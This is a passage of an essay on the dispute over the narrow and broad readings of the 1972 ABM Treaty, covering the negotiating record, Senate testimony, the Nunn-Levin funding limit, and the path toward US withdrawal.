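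The word "currently" is better evidence. Rhinelander, the negotiators' former legal adviser, argued that it would have been unnecessary if the list had been complete. Its natural function is to allow for the list to change. Sofaer read it as dating the list to 1972, but a list in a treaty signed that year didn't need a date.

Statement D is harder to reconcile with Sofaer's definition. It refers to "ABM systems" based on other physical principles and to their "components", phrases that would contradict themselves if an ABM system had to consist of the components of 1972. Holmes and Weinrod, writing for Heritage, objected that the drafters could easily have labeled the list in Article II as examples. They could have, but they came close to doing so with the word "currently", and in Statement D they used "ABM systems" for things that were not on the list.

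Sofaer was right that some parts of the treaty concern only the older technology. Article III, for example, lets each country deploy a certain number of interceptors, launchers and radars, and nobody claimed that this permitted lasers. Harbour accepts this but explains that these provisions name the three devices. Article V(1), which bans mobile and space-based defenses, refers to systems and components in general.

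The same distinction answers an argument in *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972*, by the Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1987). The staff noted that Article V(2) bans launchers that can reload rapidly but does not deal with lasers, which might fire continuously, and inferred that new technologies fell outside Article V(2) and so outside the treaty's definition of an ABM system. But Article V(2) is a rule about launchers, and a laser has no launcher. A country would also have needed a further agreement before deploying a laser at a fixed site, and that agreement could have limited how often the laser fired.

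### What a country could "create"

The broad reading draws more support from the words "created in the future". The Heritage Foundation looked up "create" in a dictionary, found meanings such as "produce", "design" and "make or bring into existence", and concluded that the negotiators had expected countries to develop and test new defenses. Nitze told McFarlane that both governments agreed that "create" could include research, development and testing.

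This part of the argument holds up. The Soviet military used the word the same way. In the English translation of a June 1985 Pravda article, Marshal Akhromeyev wrote that Article V forbids the "creation" and testing of space-based defenses.

But Akhromeyev's sentence also shows why the word does not settle the dispute. Creating a missile defense includes developing it, and on the narrow reading, whether a country may develop a new device depends on where the device is based. The Soviet Union could legally develop and test a fixed laser at Sary Shagan, as the United States could at White Sands. Statement D covered what would happen next if the laser worked. It begins by referring to Article III, which concerns deployment at fixed sites, so it is natural to read the rest as mainly about fixed devices.

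Statement D also begins its rule with "in the event", and a rule about what happens if something is created does not permit anyone to create it. For example, a law that requires people to report explosives found on their land does not permit them to make explosives there.

Holmes and Weinrod noticed that Article V and Agreed Statement E mention development and testing, but Statement D mentions only deployment. They concluded that the treaty did not limit the development and testing of new technologies. The narrow reading explains the omission equally well. On that reading, the negotiators wanted to allow the development and testing of new devices at fixed sites, so they left those words out of Statement D and relied on Article V to cover everything mobile.

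### Whether Statement D was redundant

Lawyers try to read a treaty so that every provision has some effect. If the term "ABM systems" already included lasers, Article III banned deploying them, because it bans all deployment that it doesn't expressly allow. The Republican staff concluded that the narrow reading left Statement D "superfluous". Holmes and Weinrod asked why anyone would have included it.

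One answer is that Statement D adds a standard, missing from Article III, for when a new device is capable enough to count as a component. The device has to be able to substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar. This standard is the basis for distinguishing components from adjuncts, which are unrestricted. Statement D also makes an implied ban explicit, which is an ordinary use for such a statement.

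The drafting order provides another answer. The negotiators drafted Statement D in January and February 1972 but did not settle the wording of Article III's general ban until late April. Statement D was not redundant when they wrote it, and they had little reason to reopen a hard-won compromise just because the ban they settled later overlapped with it.

Statement D is a bigger problem for the broad reading. It refers to an existing obligation under Article III and provides for talks about new limits, but does not itself ban any deployment. If lasers were not "ABM systems", Article III did not apply to them, and a country could apparently have deployed them until the two governments agreed otherwise.

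The Heritage Foundation drew roughly that conclusion in April 1985. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) also described the broad reading as permitting deployment. But the Reagan administration continued to say that the treaty banned deploying new technologies without agreement.

To keep that ban, however, Sofaer needed Article III to cover lasers. In his 1987 analysis he accepted that both sides had believed Articles I, II and III together barred deployment of all devices based on other physical principles. Article V uses the same term as Article III, "ABM systems or components". Sofaer would have had to explain why the term included lasers in Article III but not in Article V, and there is no reason in the text for the difference.

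### How the governments had applied the treaty

The Vienna Convention also requires interpreters to consider a treaty's purpose, and the broad reading would have made breakout easier. The limit of 15 test launchers and the rules about test ranges would not have applied to lasers in orbit, so a government could have launched any number of them and called them all tests.

Nitze saw another danger in reading one statement apart from the rest of the treaty. The American case against the radar near Krasnoyarsk depended on interpreting Agreed Statement F, which exempted space-tracking radars, in light of the whole treaty. If Washington insisted on the literal wording of Statement D, Moscow could do the same with Statement F.

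The Republican staff answered that when a treaty is unclear, one should prefer the reading that does less to impair a country's right to defend itself. This general principle is hard to apply to an agreement meant to limit each country's defenses. The treaty also let either country leave on six months' notice, so the narrow reading did not permanently take away either country's right of self-defense.

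Setting aside disputes over how it applied to particular tests, neither government did anything from 1972 to 1985 that the narrow reading prohibited. This is limited evidence that they accepted that reading, because neither country had a laser weapon ready to test in space. Officials' statements from those years are more informative.

The American president's annual reports to Congress on the arms control effects of new weapons consistently gave the narrow reading from fiscal year 1979 through fiscal year 1985. The last of these reports stated that the ban on developing and testing space-based defenses "applies to directed-energy technologies", meaning lasers and particle beams. Sofaer acknowledged that the United States also seemed to have followed the narrow reading in talks with the Soviet Union from 1973 to 1985.

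The most useful Soviet evidence comes from a 1976 conversation during the negotiations for SALT II, a treaty on offensive weapons. The American negotiator Ralph Earle wanted a rule on multiple-warhead missiles to cover future designs, and he suggested using the word "currently", as in Article II of the ABM Treaty. Viktor Karpov, by then the chief Soviet negotiator, replied that the word was appropriate in the ABM Treaty "because of the unlimited duration", but not in a treaty that would expire. His answer makes sense only if "currently" extended the ABM Treaty's definition to technologies that did not exist yet. Karpov could not have been arguing against SDI, which Reagan announced seven years later.

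Later Soviet statements were more explicit but also more self-interested. In April 1983, a month after Reagan's speech, Colonel General Nikolai Chervov of the General Staff said that Article V banned space-based defenses using lasers, microwaves and beam weapons. In June 1985, Akhromeyev wrote that the whole treaty applied to the weapons SDI was developing, because they were meant to replace interceptor missiles.

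Sofaer nevertheless maintained that the Soviet Union began stating the narrow reading only after the American announcement that October. The Republican staff dated the change to March 1985. Both dates are too late, because Chervov had already stated the narrow reading in 1983.

Supporters of the broad reading also cited Marshal Andrei Grechko, the Soviet defense minister, who said in 1972 that the treaty put no limits on "research and experimental work" on missile defense. But Grechko did not mention new technologies, and his statement also fits the narrow reading, since the treaty allowed all laboratory work and tests of fixed land-based defenses.

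The Vienna Convention may not have bound either country on this question. In *Broad Interpretation*, a March 1987 memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, Nitze pointed out that the United States had signed the Convention but never ratified it, and that the Soviet Union had joined only in April 1986. Soviet officials had long said that they considered themselves bound only by obligations they had formally accepted. Nitze reported an old American argument that the United States should not be bound by a treaty reading that the Soviet Union did not think applied to itself.

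The State Department called the broad reading "fully justified", while the Pentagon wanted to call it "the legally correct interpretation". Sofaer told reporters that his job as a lawyer was to inform the president of "the scope of his discretion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

Arguing that a government may choose between the readings is easier than showing that the other reading is wrong, because it requires only an ambiguity in the text. Under the Vienna Convention, though, ambiguity is a reason to consult other evidence and does not leave each government free to choose. The reciprocity argument was fair in principle, but by 1985 senior Soviet officers had publicly said that the ban on space-based defenses included lasers, so the Soviets would have found it difficult to claim an exemption for their own.

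### What Soviet negotiators accepted

Sofaer relied most heavily on the negotiating record. According to the Los Angeles Times, he and Senator Pete Wilson of California said it showed that the Soviets had never agreed to American proposals to ban testing and developing new space-based defenses. The record consists of American cables, instructions and memoranda of conversations. The Soviet government never accepted it as a joint account, and the public has seen only the parts that Sofaer, Nunn and others released.

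In August 1971, in National Security Decision Memorandum 127, Nixon instructed his negotiators to seek a ban on mobile and space-based defenses. The ban was to cover any new components that could "perform the functions" of interceptors, launchers and radars. He also told the delegation to protect the testing of fixed land-based lasers but to prohibit their deployment.

Because the United States had a secret research program on such lasers, the directive barred the negotiators from discussing which new technologies might be useful for missile defense. They had to persuade the Soviet Union to give up weapons based on these technologies without describing them.

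Holmes and Weinrod report that Sofaer rejected this account, arguing that the record contained so many American references to lasers that the delegation could not have been trying to keep them secret. But a government can mention lasers and still conceal what its laboratories are doing with them. Secrecy matters here mainly because it helps explain the treaty's vague wording. Naming space-based lasers in the treaty would have avoided much of the later dispute.

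On August 17, 1971, the American delegation presented two paragraphs. One banned developing, producing, testing or deploying interceptors, launchers, radars "or other devices to perform the functions of these components" in any mobile or space-based form. The other banned deploying such "other devices" even at fixed sites. Gerard Smith told the Soviet delegation that the agreement would apply to "all types of ABM systems, including possible future types".

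Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, said he would have the proposal studied carefully. His colleagues asked how anyone could limit a system without specifying it. They asked partly to learn about American research, but they also seem to have worried that "other devices" might include their air defenses, which they were determined to keep out of the treaty.

The released record contains many Soviet objections, but they all concern the paragraph on fixed sites. This is not very surprising, because the powerful lasers of 1971 needed large buildings and few people expected one in orbit soon. A ban on deploying lasers on the ground would have affected a program that the Soviet Union might have wanted.

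Karpov and Sidney Graybeal then worked on the paragraph about mobile defenses. Karpov proposed replacing the American list with the general phrase "ABM systems and their components", and said on September 15 that this made the words "other devices" unnecessary. Graybeal said he took the new wording to mean "any type of present or future components". According to the American record, Karpov agreed. Nine days later the delegation reported to Washington that the two sides had provisionally agreed on a ban that covered components of future systems.

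Sofaer suggested that Karpov might have been thinking of improved versions of the old components, such as faster interceptors. This is possible, but Karpov was explaining why the treaty no longer needed a phrase about *other* devices, and nobody would call a faster interceptor an "other device". Graybeal told the Senate in 1988 that the conversation with Karpov had been more detailed than the written record, and that he had no doubt Karpov understood. He was recalling it nearly 17 years later, so the 1971 cable deserves more weight.

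When the two sides defined ABM systems that December, the Americans wanted a definition based on function, while the Soviets wanted one based on particular technologies. Raymond Garthoff, an American negotiator, proposed a sentence about function followed by a list of the three components. His Soviet counterpart, Oleg Grinevsky, asked for a connecting phrase such as "namely" or "consisting of". Garthoff reminded him that both sides recognized there could be future systems, and offered "currently consisting of".

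The Soviet delegation accepted the phrase the next day, though Grinevsky and a colleague said privately that some members had strongly objected. It is hard to see why they would have objected to "currently" if they thought the definition covered only the three components listed. Sofaer did not mention this exchange in his analyses or include it in the excerpts he released.

The Republican staff made a stronger argument from the same conversation, in which Garthoff had assured the Soviets that another part of the treaty would settle what to do about future systems. The staff argued that the Soviet delegation had accepted "currently" only on that understanding, so Article II could not have brought lasers under the treaty's restrictions. But Garthoff was talking about whether to ban the deployment of all future systems, which was still undecided in December, and not about the ban on mobile defenses,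 which the negotiators had already drafted in September.

The argument about deployment at fixed sites continued into the new year. Another Soviet negotiator, Aleksandr Shchukin, asked why the treaty should prohibit technologies that might make the permitted defenses more efficient. Nitze answered that the technologies might make them so efficient that the limit of 100 interceptors would no longer mean anything. Shchukin then proposed that neither country deploy such a system until both had agreed on limits, and this proposal became Statement D.

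During these talks, Soviet negotiators repeatedly treated future technologies as covered by the treaty. One of them, Vadim Chulitsky, argued against a separate ban on deploying future systems, saying the existing ban on air-based and space-based defenses was "adequate to cover the problem". On January 14, 1972, Nitze said that Articles I and III would prevent the deployment of future systems without agreement, and Shchukin added that Article II would too. Soviet negotiators also asked for the words "systems" and "components" in Statement D because Article II used both.

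Nitze came to read this history differently. In October 1985 he told McFarlane that the Soviet Union had resisted strict controls on future systems and had reluctantly accepted only the limit on deployment in Statement D. In his 1987 memorandum, he wrote that the United States had tried to ban devices that could substitute for the older components, but "in that, we failed".

This is partly true. The Soviets removed the words "other devices" from Article V, and they would not accept a flat ban on new defenses at fixed sites. But Nitze had supported the narrow reading in 1972, in letters in 1977 and in a speech as late as May 1985. Eight other members of the delegation, including Smith, Garthoff and Rhinelander, wrote in March 1987 that they were convinced their Soviet counterparts had shared the narrow reading. William Sims, the lawyer who compiled the record for Sofaer, found that record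 "compelling in its support of the narrow interpretation".

Holmes and Weinrod used one of Rhinelander's 1972 memoranda against him because it had raised concerns about imprecise language. Early drafts of his analysis marked the ban on new mobile devices as not fully agreed. He worried about whether the Soviets had accepted the exception for adjuncts, and he noticed that the word order might permit testing a mobile component if it belonged to a larger fixed system. The delegation raised both matters with the Soviets and resolved them, and his final analysis gave the narrow reading.

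Sofaer's claim that the Soviets refused limits on future systems is partly right about fixed sites and wrong about space. The narrow reading still depends on linking the definition in Article II to the ban in Article V, and no Soviet official signed a sentence saying that the ban included new technologies. Even Representative Stephen Solarz, who favored the narrow reading, complained that the negotiators should not have allowed ambiguities in Statement D. The words "present or future" appear in an American account of what Karpov accepted, but they would have been much better placed in Article V.

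### Rockets with new guidance systems

The broad reading was of doubtful use for the weapon SDI's managers most wanted to test. In 1987 they hoped to put small rockets in orbit to destroy Soviet missiles by colliding with them. Article II lists interceptor missiles, so even Sofaer's interpretation seemed to prohibit testing these rockets in space.

Supporters argued that the rockets used "other physical principles". Radar guided the interceptors of 1972, which carried nuclear warheads, while the new ones would find their targets with infrared sensors and hit them directly. Holmes and Weinrod considered the difference fundamental. But a Heritage Foundation paper from April 1985 had listed a similar weapon under traditional technologies, though it treated the infrared sensor as new. That weapon, the Homing Overlay Experiment, was a ground-launched rocket with an infrared sensor and a nonexplosive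 warhead.

Nitze repeatedly asked Pentagon officials why they wanted the broad reading, and each time their example was the interception they hoped to add to the Delta 181 flight. In his memorandum to Shultz, he set out what the Pentagon's lawyers would have to prove.

If the rocket was an "ABM interceptor missile", Article V banned testing it from a launcher in space. If it was some other kind of missile, Article VI banned giving it the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing it in an ABM mode. Lasers did not face this difficulty, because Article VI covers only missiles, launchers and radars. To avoid both bans, the Pentagon suggested calling the rocket a "hybrid" component, based on other physical principles because of its guidance system. Nitze could not see how this would stop the rocket from being a missile under Article VI.

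The Pentagon would also have had to show that the launcher was a hybrid. As evidence, its lawyers proposed to cite the new kind of sensor the launcher carried. Nitze replied that the sensor was there for convenience and could have been somewhere else.

The argument also required the technology to be newer than it was. In the early 1960s the United States had studied space-based interceptors under a program called BAMBI. At the time of the treaty, it was working on infrared-guided interceptors that would hit their targets directly, including a version that carried several on a single rocket. After the signing, the program's manager told Congress that the treaty prohibited the version with several warheads, and that he had canceled it. He evidently thought that infrared-guided interceptors counted as interceptors under the treaty.

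Administration lawyers tried to avoid the historical problem by saying that "other" meant different from the components listed in Article II, even if engineers already understood the technology in 1972. This reading made BAMBI irrelevant but created a problem for ERIS, a ground-based rocket that SDI was developing. ERIS also used infrared guidance and destroyed its target by collision. If those features made it a new kind of system, the United States could not deploy it at Grand Forks without Soviet agreement. But Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the treaty allowed 100 ERIS interceptors there because they were ordinary ABM interceptors.

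Some officials wanted to go further and exempt every part of a missile defense if any one part used new physical principles. A single laser or infrared sensor could then have exempted all the associated rockets and launchers from the ban on testing. Nitze asked whether the United States would accept it if the Soviet Union put a new guidance system in the Galosh interceptors around Moscow and then claimed that most of the treaty no longer applied to them. He wrote that common sense "would suggest the answer must be no."

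## Who could settle the treaty's meaning

No court ruled on whether the narrow or the broad reading of the ABM Treaty was correct. The treaty did not provide for a judge or an arbitrator, and the Standing Consultative Commission could settle a question only if both governments agreed. The Reagan administration believed the president could choose the reading for the United States. Many senators disagreed, because they thought the Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 on the understanding that the narrow reading was correct.

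### The announcement of October 1985

On October 3, 1985, six former defense secretaries, including McNamara and Laird, marked the treaty's anniversary by asking both governments not to undermine it. The next day, a group of senior officials chaired by McFarlane met in Washington. *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish, 1986) reports that the group adopted the broad reading at that meeting. The details are uncertain because the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* lists handwritten notes of the meeting but no minutes.

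The new reading came from the office of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who had long disliked the treaty. He had told Congress in 1982 that he was sorry it did not expire (Hildreth 1987, *The Reagan Administration Posture Toward the ABM Treaty*).

On October 6, McFarlane said on "Meet the Press" that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of defenses based on new physical concepts, and ruled out only their deployment. In his memorandum the next day, Nitze pointed out that officials had until then told Congress and the allies something different. He advised the administration to assure them that SDI would not grow beyond the program described that March, which fitted the narrow reading. But he also wanted to keep a looser reading available in case the Soviet Union did not return to compliance.

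Gerard Smith, who had led the negotiations, complained that the new reading would make the treaty "a dead letter". Many European members of NATO also opposed the new reading.

Reagan met his advisers on October 11 to decide how the government should interpret the treaty, five days after McFarlane had publicly announced a new interpretation. In a memorandum for the meeting, McFarlane explained that officials had come across the new interpretation while looking for the limits on SDI research. The meeting lasted about an hour. According to Irish, it was a "knock down, drag out" argument in which Shultz hinted that he might resign.

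The White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985) records Reagan's decision. He judged the broad reading "fully justified" but saw no need to redesign SDI around it as long as the program received the support it needed. Shultz announced this policy later that month in response to the NATO criticism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*.

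The policy reassured the allies but left the administration free to change its mind. Perle said that the restraint was temporary. A government statement on arms control for 1986 warned that the administration would switch from the narrow reading to the broad one unless Congress approved the money it had requested for SDI.

The administration had no obvious reason to raise the matter in 1985, when no SDI project was due to leave the research stage until the early 1990s. Irish suggests that the Pentagon wanted to stop Reagan from reaffirming the narrow reading at his first meeting with Gorbachev, in Geneva that November. This seems likely, since Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sent Reagan a letter just before the meeting, which reached the press, urging him to reject any agreement that limited SDI in this way.

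### What the Senate heard in 1972

Under the US Constitution, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. In 1972 the senators questioned Nixon's officials about the ABM Treaty before they voted. In February 1987 Shultz acknowledged to Reagan that Laird had given the senators the narrow interpretation. Weinberger replied that Laird had been talking about traditional technologies and that his remarks should not bind the administration.

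Weinberger's answer is hard to accept because Senator Buckley, one of the treaty's two opponents, had complained before the vote that Article V would prohibit developing and testing a space-based laser.

Sofaer argued that a later president does not have to follow everything officials said at the hearings, because the Senate consents to the treaty itself and not to the explanations it receives. Critics called this the Sofaer doctrine. The administration later accepted that an official explanation could bind a president, but only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it.

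There is a reasonable case for giving the president this freedom. A treaty is an agreement with another government, and the Soviet Union had not taken part in the Senate's hearings. If American officials had described to the Senate a ban that Soviet negotiators never accepted, the United States would have been the only country observing it. Senator Wilson believed this had happened. The Los Angeles Times reported him as saying that the negotiators had wrongly told the Senate they had obtained the narrow reading. Nunn conceded that if Wilson was right, "there would be a first-class royal mess", with one contract between the superpowers and another between the president and the Senate.

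The president also has to apply treaties to equipment that nobody discussed at the hearings. Officials may answer hundreds of questions about a treaty, sometimes carelessly, and treating every answer as law would be unworkable. Holmes and Weinrod argued that the two readings of the ABM Treaty were equally correct in law, so the choice between them was a matter of policy. Presidents normally make such choices in foreign affairs.

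A president can even end some treaties without the Senate, as Jimmy Carter did with the defense treaty with Taiwan. A president could have that power but not the power to adopt a looser reading of a treaty, because the two have different consequences. To leave the ABM Treaty, Reagan would have had to give six months' notice and explain his reasons, and the Soviet Union would have been free of its limits too. With the broad reading, he could have tested weapons in space while still holding the Soviet Union to the rest of the treaty.

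Senators replied that they had to trust what officials told them, because they usually did not see the secret record of the negotiations. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) describes how Nunn and several colleagues spent many months getting the ABM record from the administration, which had wanted senators to accept the new reading without examining it. If testimony counted for little, the Senate would have to study the full record of every treaty and write its own assumptions into each resolution of approval. Nunn warned that the Senate's role in making treaties could otherwise become "meaningless".

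The Sofaer doctrine makes the most sense for a stray remark about a minor provision. It was much weaker here, because Laird had answered a question about the disputed point and later administrations had repeated the same reading to Congress for years.

Views on the Senate's role also seem to have depended on who was president. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton is Bypassing the Senate on the ABM Treaty* insisted that Clinton needed the Senate's consent to put a new agreement with Russia into effect. A new agreement differs from a new reading of an old one, so Heritage was not strictly contradicting itself. But the broad reading would have changed what the treaty allowed at least as much as many amendments do.

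### The Senate's studies, funding limit and treaty condition

Nunn warned Reagan in February 1987 that an abrupt change of interpretation would cause "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions". In March he presented his conclusions about the treaty to the Senate over three days. These conclusions had no legal force, because one senator cannot decide what a treaty means, but they made the broad reading much harder to defend.

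On the first day, Nunn reported that he had found no statement in the ratification record that explicitly supported the administration. Sofaer conceded the next day that his own review of that record had been "incomplete", according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*. Nunn then acknowledged "some ambiguities" in the negotiating record but did not think they showed that Nixon had made one agreement with Moscow and presented a different one to the Senate.

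Nunn's position added to the effect, because he was a Democrat who was conservative on defense and his committee wrote the annual bill authorizing the Pentagon's programs. He also did not rule out missile defense. He said the United States could amend or withdraw from the treaty if it came to need a system like SDI, though he was proposing neither at the time.

Nunn and Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, then proposed an amendment to the defense bill that would bar the Pentagon from spending money on SDI tests that went beyond the narrow reading unless Congress approved them. Republicans held up the bill for about four months. In September 1987 the Senate voted 58 to 38 for the restriction, largely along party lines, according to the Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*. Reagan maintained that he could change the interpretation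 on his own authority but said he would consult Congress first.

The compromise that became law that December allowed the Pentagon to develop and test missile defenses only in the ways SDI's managers had described in a report to Congress that April. The plans in that report followed the narrow reading, so the law had much the same effect as the original amendment without declaring either reading correct. Congress included similar limits in later defense bills.

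Under the funding limit, an official who paid for a prohibited test would have broken American law, whatever the treaty meant. The limit did not change the United States' obligations to the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government could not enforce it. Reagan could also still say that the broad reading was right.

The Senate also used its power over treaties. In 1987 the administration was completing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Nunn wrote to Reagan that he would demand the complete negotiating record unless the administration backed away from the legal doctrine behind the broad reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty*. Reviewing the record of six years of talks could have delayed the treaty considerably.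 In the same letter, which the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Stall New Arms Pact* also quotes, he said he would much rather return to a system in which senators could rely on what officials told them.

The Senate approved the INF Treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5 but attached a condition associated with Senator Joseph Biden. The condition required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it when the Senate gave its consent. That understanding would come first from the text and then from the authoritative explanations of the president's representatives. A president could adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate consented to a new treaty or protocol, or if a new law was enacted.

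The Senate's condition was a direct response to the Sofaer doctrine, but it applied to the INF Treaty and did not amend the ABM Treaty. It also bound only the United States. Reagan ratified the INF Treaty but objected that a Senate condition could not change the powers the Constitution gave him, so the two branches never agreed on the constitutional question. The Senate restated the principle when it approved later arms treaties, which at least warned future presidents that it expected to hold them to their officials' testimony.

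### What the Soviet Union could do about it

The Soviet Union rejected the broad reading almost at once. In Pravda on October 19, 1985, Marshal Akhromeyev called it "deliberate deceit". Perle accepted that if the broad reading was right, the Soviet Union could also develop and test such weapons.

Soviet leaders could not stop an American test, but they could refuse an agreement Reagan wanted. The two governments were negotiating START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*, Soviet officials said SDI was blocking an agreement and insisted on the narrow reading. Nitze told Shultz in a *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the United States could not get a START agreement without also reaching an understanding on which work on new missile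 defenses the ABM Treaty permitted.

The Americans used the link as well. They would agree to limits on space defenses only if the Soviet Union accepted cuts in offensive weapons at the same time. According to a State Department account of a March 1987 meeting, American officials thought Moscow was trying to break this link, and they all wanted to keep it.

In Washington in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to observe the treaty "as signed in 1972" for a period they had yet to set. Both countries could conduct whatever research, development and testing the treaty permitted. The wording was close to what Reagan had offered at Reykjavik, and it let each leader claim he had protected his own reading of the treaty.

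The Soviet Union stopped insisting on a separate agreement about space defenses in September 1989, when Shevardnadze met Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming. But Shevardnadze warned that his government might leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Soviet officials put the warning in a formal statement in June 1991, a month before the two presidents signed START.

By dropping the link, the Soviet Union gave up its ability to block START over missile defense. Its threat to leave START was weaker at first, but it could influence American decisions for years. In 1996 General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Nunn about a Republican bill on national missile defense. In the letter, which a senator read into the Congressional Record, he cited the Soviet statement and warned that trying to change or leave the ABM Treaty might keep Russia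 from ratifying START II.

By then, the United States had officially returned to the narrow reading. George H. W. Bush's administration followed it in practice but did not renounce the broad one. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the narrow reading was correct. Supporters of the broad reading could object to Clinton's choice, but having argued that Reagan was free to choose a reading, they had little reason to deny Clinton the same right.

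### Why the tests stayed within the narrow reading

The best evidence of what restrained the Reagan administration comes from two White House meetings in February 1987, a month before Nunn presented his studies. Weinberger wanted Reagan to immediately redesign SDI around the broad reading. According to the State Department's minutes of the first meeting, which are not verbatim, Attorney General Edwin Meese said the administration's lawyers generally accepted that reading. Shultz also supported the change but wanted to win over Congress and the allies first.

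Reagan asked why he could not simply go ahead without an announcement. Carlucci, his national security adviser, answered that Congress might cut SDI's funding if it was surprised. Shultz had already pointed out that the law funding the program limited it to the narrow reading. Congress therefore had some control over the tests months before the Nunn-Levin vote.

News of the first meeting leaked. Before the second, Carlucci's staff wrote that the leak had made it "virtually impossible" for Reagan simply to restructure the program, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. They drew up a timetable for finishing the legal work, consulting Congress and making the change by May 2, before congressional committees wrote the next defense bill. At the meeting, Shultz told Weinberger to make sure the law permitted any spending he planned on tests that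 went beyond the narrow reading. Reagan's congressional liaison, Will Ball, warned that Congress supported SDI by very thin margins.

Reagan ordered consultations in *National Security Decision Directive 261*. In March he postponed his decision until Sofaer finished another legal study, and the change planned for May did not happen.

The treaty's wording had little direct influence on these discussions. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to check some new legal evidence, but most of the argument was about how to make the broad reading acceptable, not whether it was correct. The wording mattered more in Congress, where Nunn could show that the text and what officials had told the Senate strongly supported the traditional reading. This made the funding limit easier to defend as a way of keeping an existing promise.

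The allies also had some influence. European governments could not prohibit a test, but they could make a change in interpretation slower and more embarrassing. According to Sofaer's *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State*, the administration had promised to notify the allies before making such a change. In March 1987 the head of SDI visited the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, to discuss the program.

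Congress could block a test by refusing to pay for it, and by early 1988 this power was affecting the legal advice. The White House had asked Sofaer whether interceptors that destroyed missiles by collision used "other physical principles". In his *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State*, he told Shultz that he was undecided on at least one major issue. Officials had also taken conflicting positions in public. Whatever he concluded, Sofaer expected Congress to side with Nunn, who held that the space-based interceptors could not be tested, because other Democrats would defer to Nunn.

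Sofaer suggested asking for money for less controversial tests, including tests of the interceptor's sensors in space. He wrote that the administration could still request the full tests but should know that it might lose and would mainly be "making a record". He had also concluded that the United States had to discuss these interceptors with the Soviet Union in the Standing Consultative Commission.

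This took less restraint than it might seem, because the administration gave up only a few early tests by waiting. Weinberger admitted at the first February meeting that the Pentagon had nothing ready to deploy, and he thought the first test of several parts of a defense together might take place in 1988 or 1989. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also saw value in keeping the treaty, because they believed the United States would not benefit if the Soviet Union left it.

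The funding limit worked because a majority in Congress wanted to restrict SDI, and it lasted only as long as Congress kept passing it. By 1996 Republicans controlled both houses, and their leaders, Bob Dole and Newt Gingrich, were backing the bill that had worried Shalikashvili. The bill would have directed the Pentagon to deploy a national missile defense.

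## Why the United States withdrew, and what it tested afterwards

The Republican bill of 1996 never became law, but Congress kept pressing for a national missile defense. In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, and many Americans concluded that a small, isolated country might soon be able to reach the United States with a missile. In July 1999 Clinton signed the National Missile Defense Act, which made it American policy to deploy a defense against a limited attack as soon as the technology was ready.

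### From Clinton's plan to Bush's

Clinton's planners wanted to put up to 100 interceptors at one site, most likely Fort Greely, an army base in Alaska. Each interceptor would release a "kill vehicle", a small device that steers itself into the path of a warhead and destroys it by collision rather than with a nuclear explosion.

The plan conflicted with the treaty, although it looked modest next to the one site and 100 interceptors the treaty allowed. The United States had chosen Grand Forks as its site, and Article I banned a defense of the whole country, however few interceptors it had. The Pentagon could therefore legally test the system at Kwajalein but could not deploy it in Alaska without Russia's agreement. The Clinton administration tried and failed to negotiate amendments that would have allowed a limited defense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day the Earth Didn’t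 Stand Still*.

The expected cost also rose. *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions* (Boese, 2000) reported that the Pentagon had for months cited only the $12.7 billion it had budgeted for 1999 to 2005. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of government programs for Congress, put all three planned stages at nearly $49 billion through 2015. Two of the first three interception attempts failed, and in September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

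George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, wanted a much broader program, with defenses on land, on ships, on aircraft and in space. He asked for $8.3 billion for the next fiscal year, 57 percent more than Congress had approved for the current one. Clinton's plan had conflicted with the treaty only at deployment, but Bush's would conflict with Article V as soon as engineers began field-testing mobile or space-based equipment.

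The Pentagon also changed how it designed tests. In the 1980s, SDI's managers had weakened their equipment to comply with the treaty. Bush's officials told planners to ignore the treaty and let a compliance group judge each test afterward. One official acknowledged in July 2001 that "until now we haven't had a problem with treaty compliance", according to International Information Programs, a State Department news service.

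Senator Levin, who had helped write the 1987 funding limit and now chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, described in the Arms Control Association's *A Debate Deferred* how he tried to find out whether the program would break the treaty. On June 13, 2001, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the program, told the committee that he knew of no activity in the coming fiscal year that would break it. Two weeks later Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said he did not know whether any would. In July the administration said it expected the program to conflict with the treaty within "months, not years". Levin then asked Rumsfeld in writing whether any planned activity would violate the treaty or cause the United States to leave it. Rumsfeld answered on September 10 that he had no plans to violate the treaty, but he did not say whether any planned activity would cause the United States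 to leave it.

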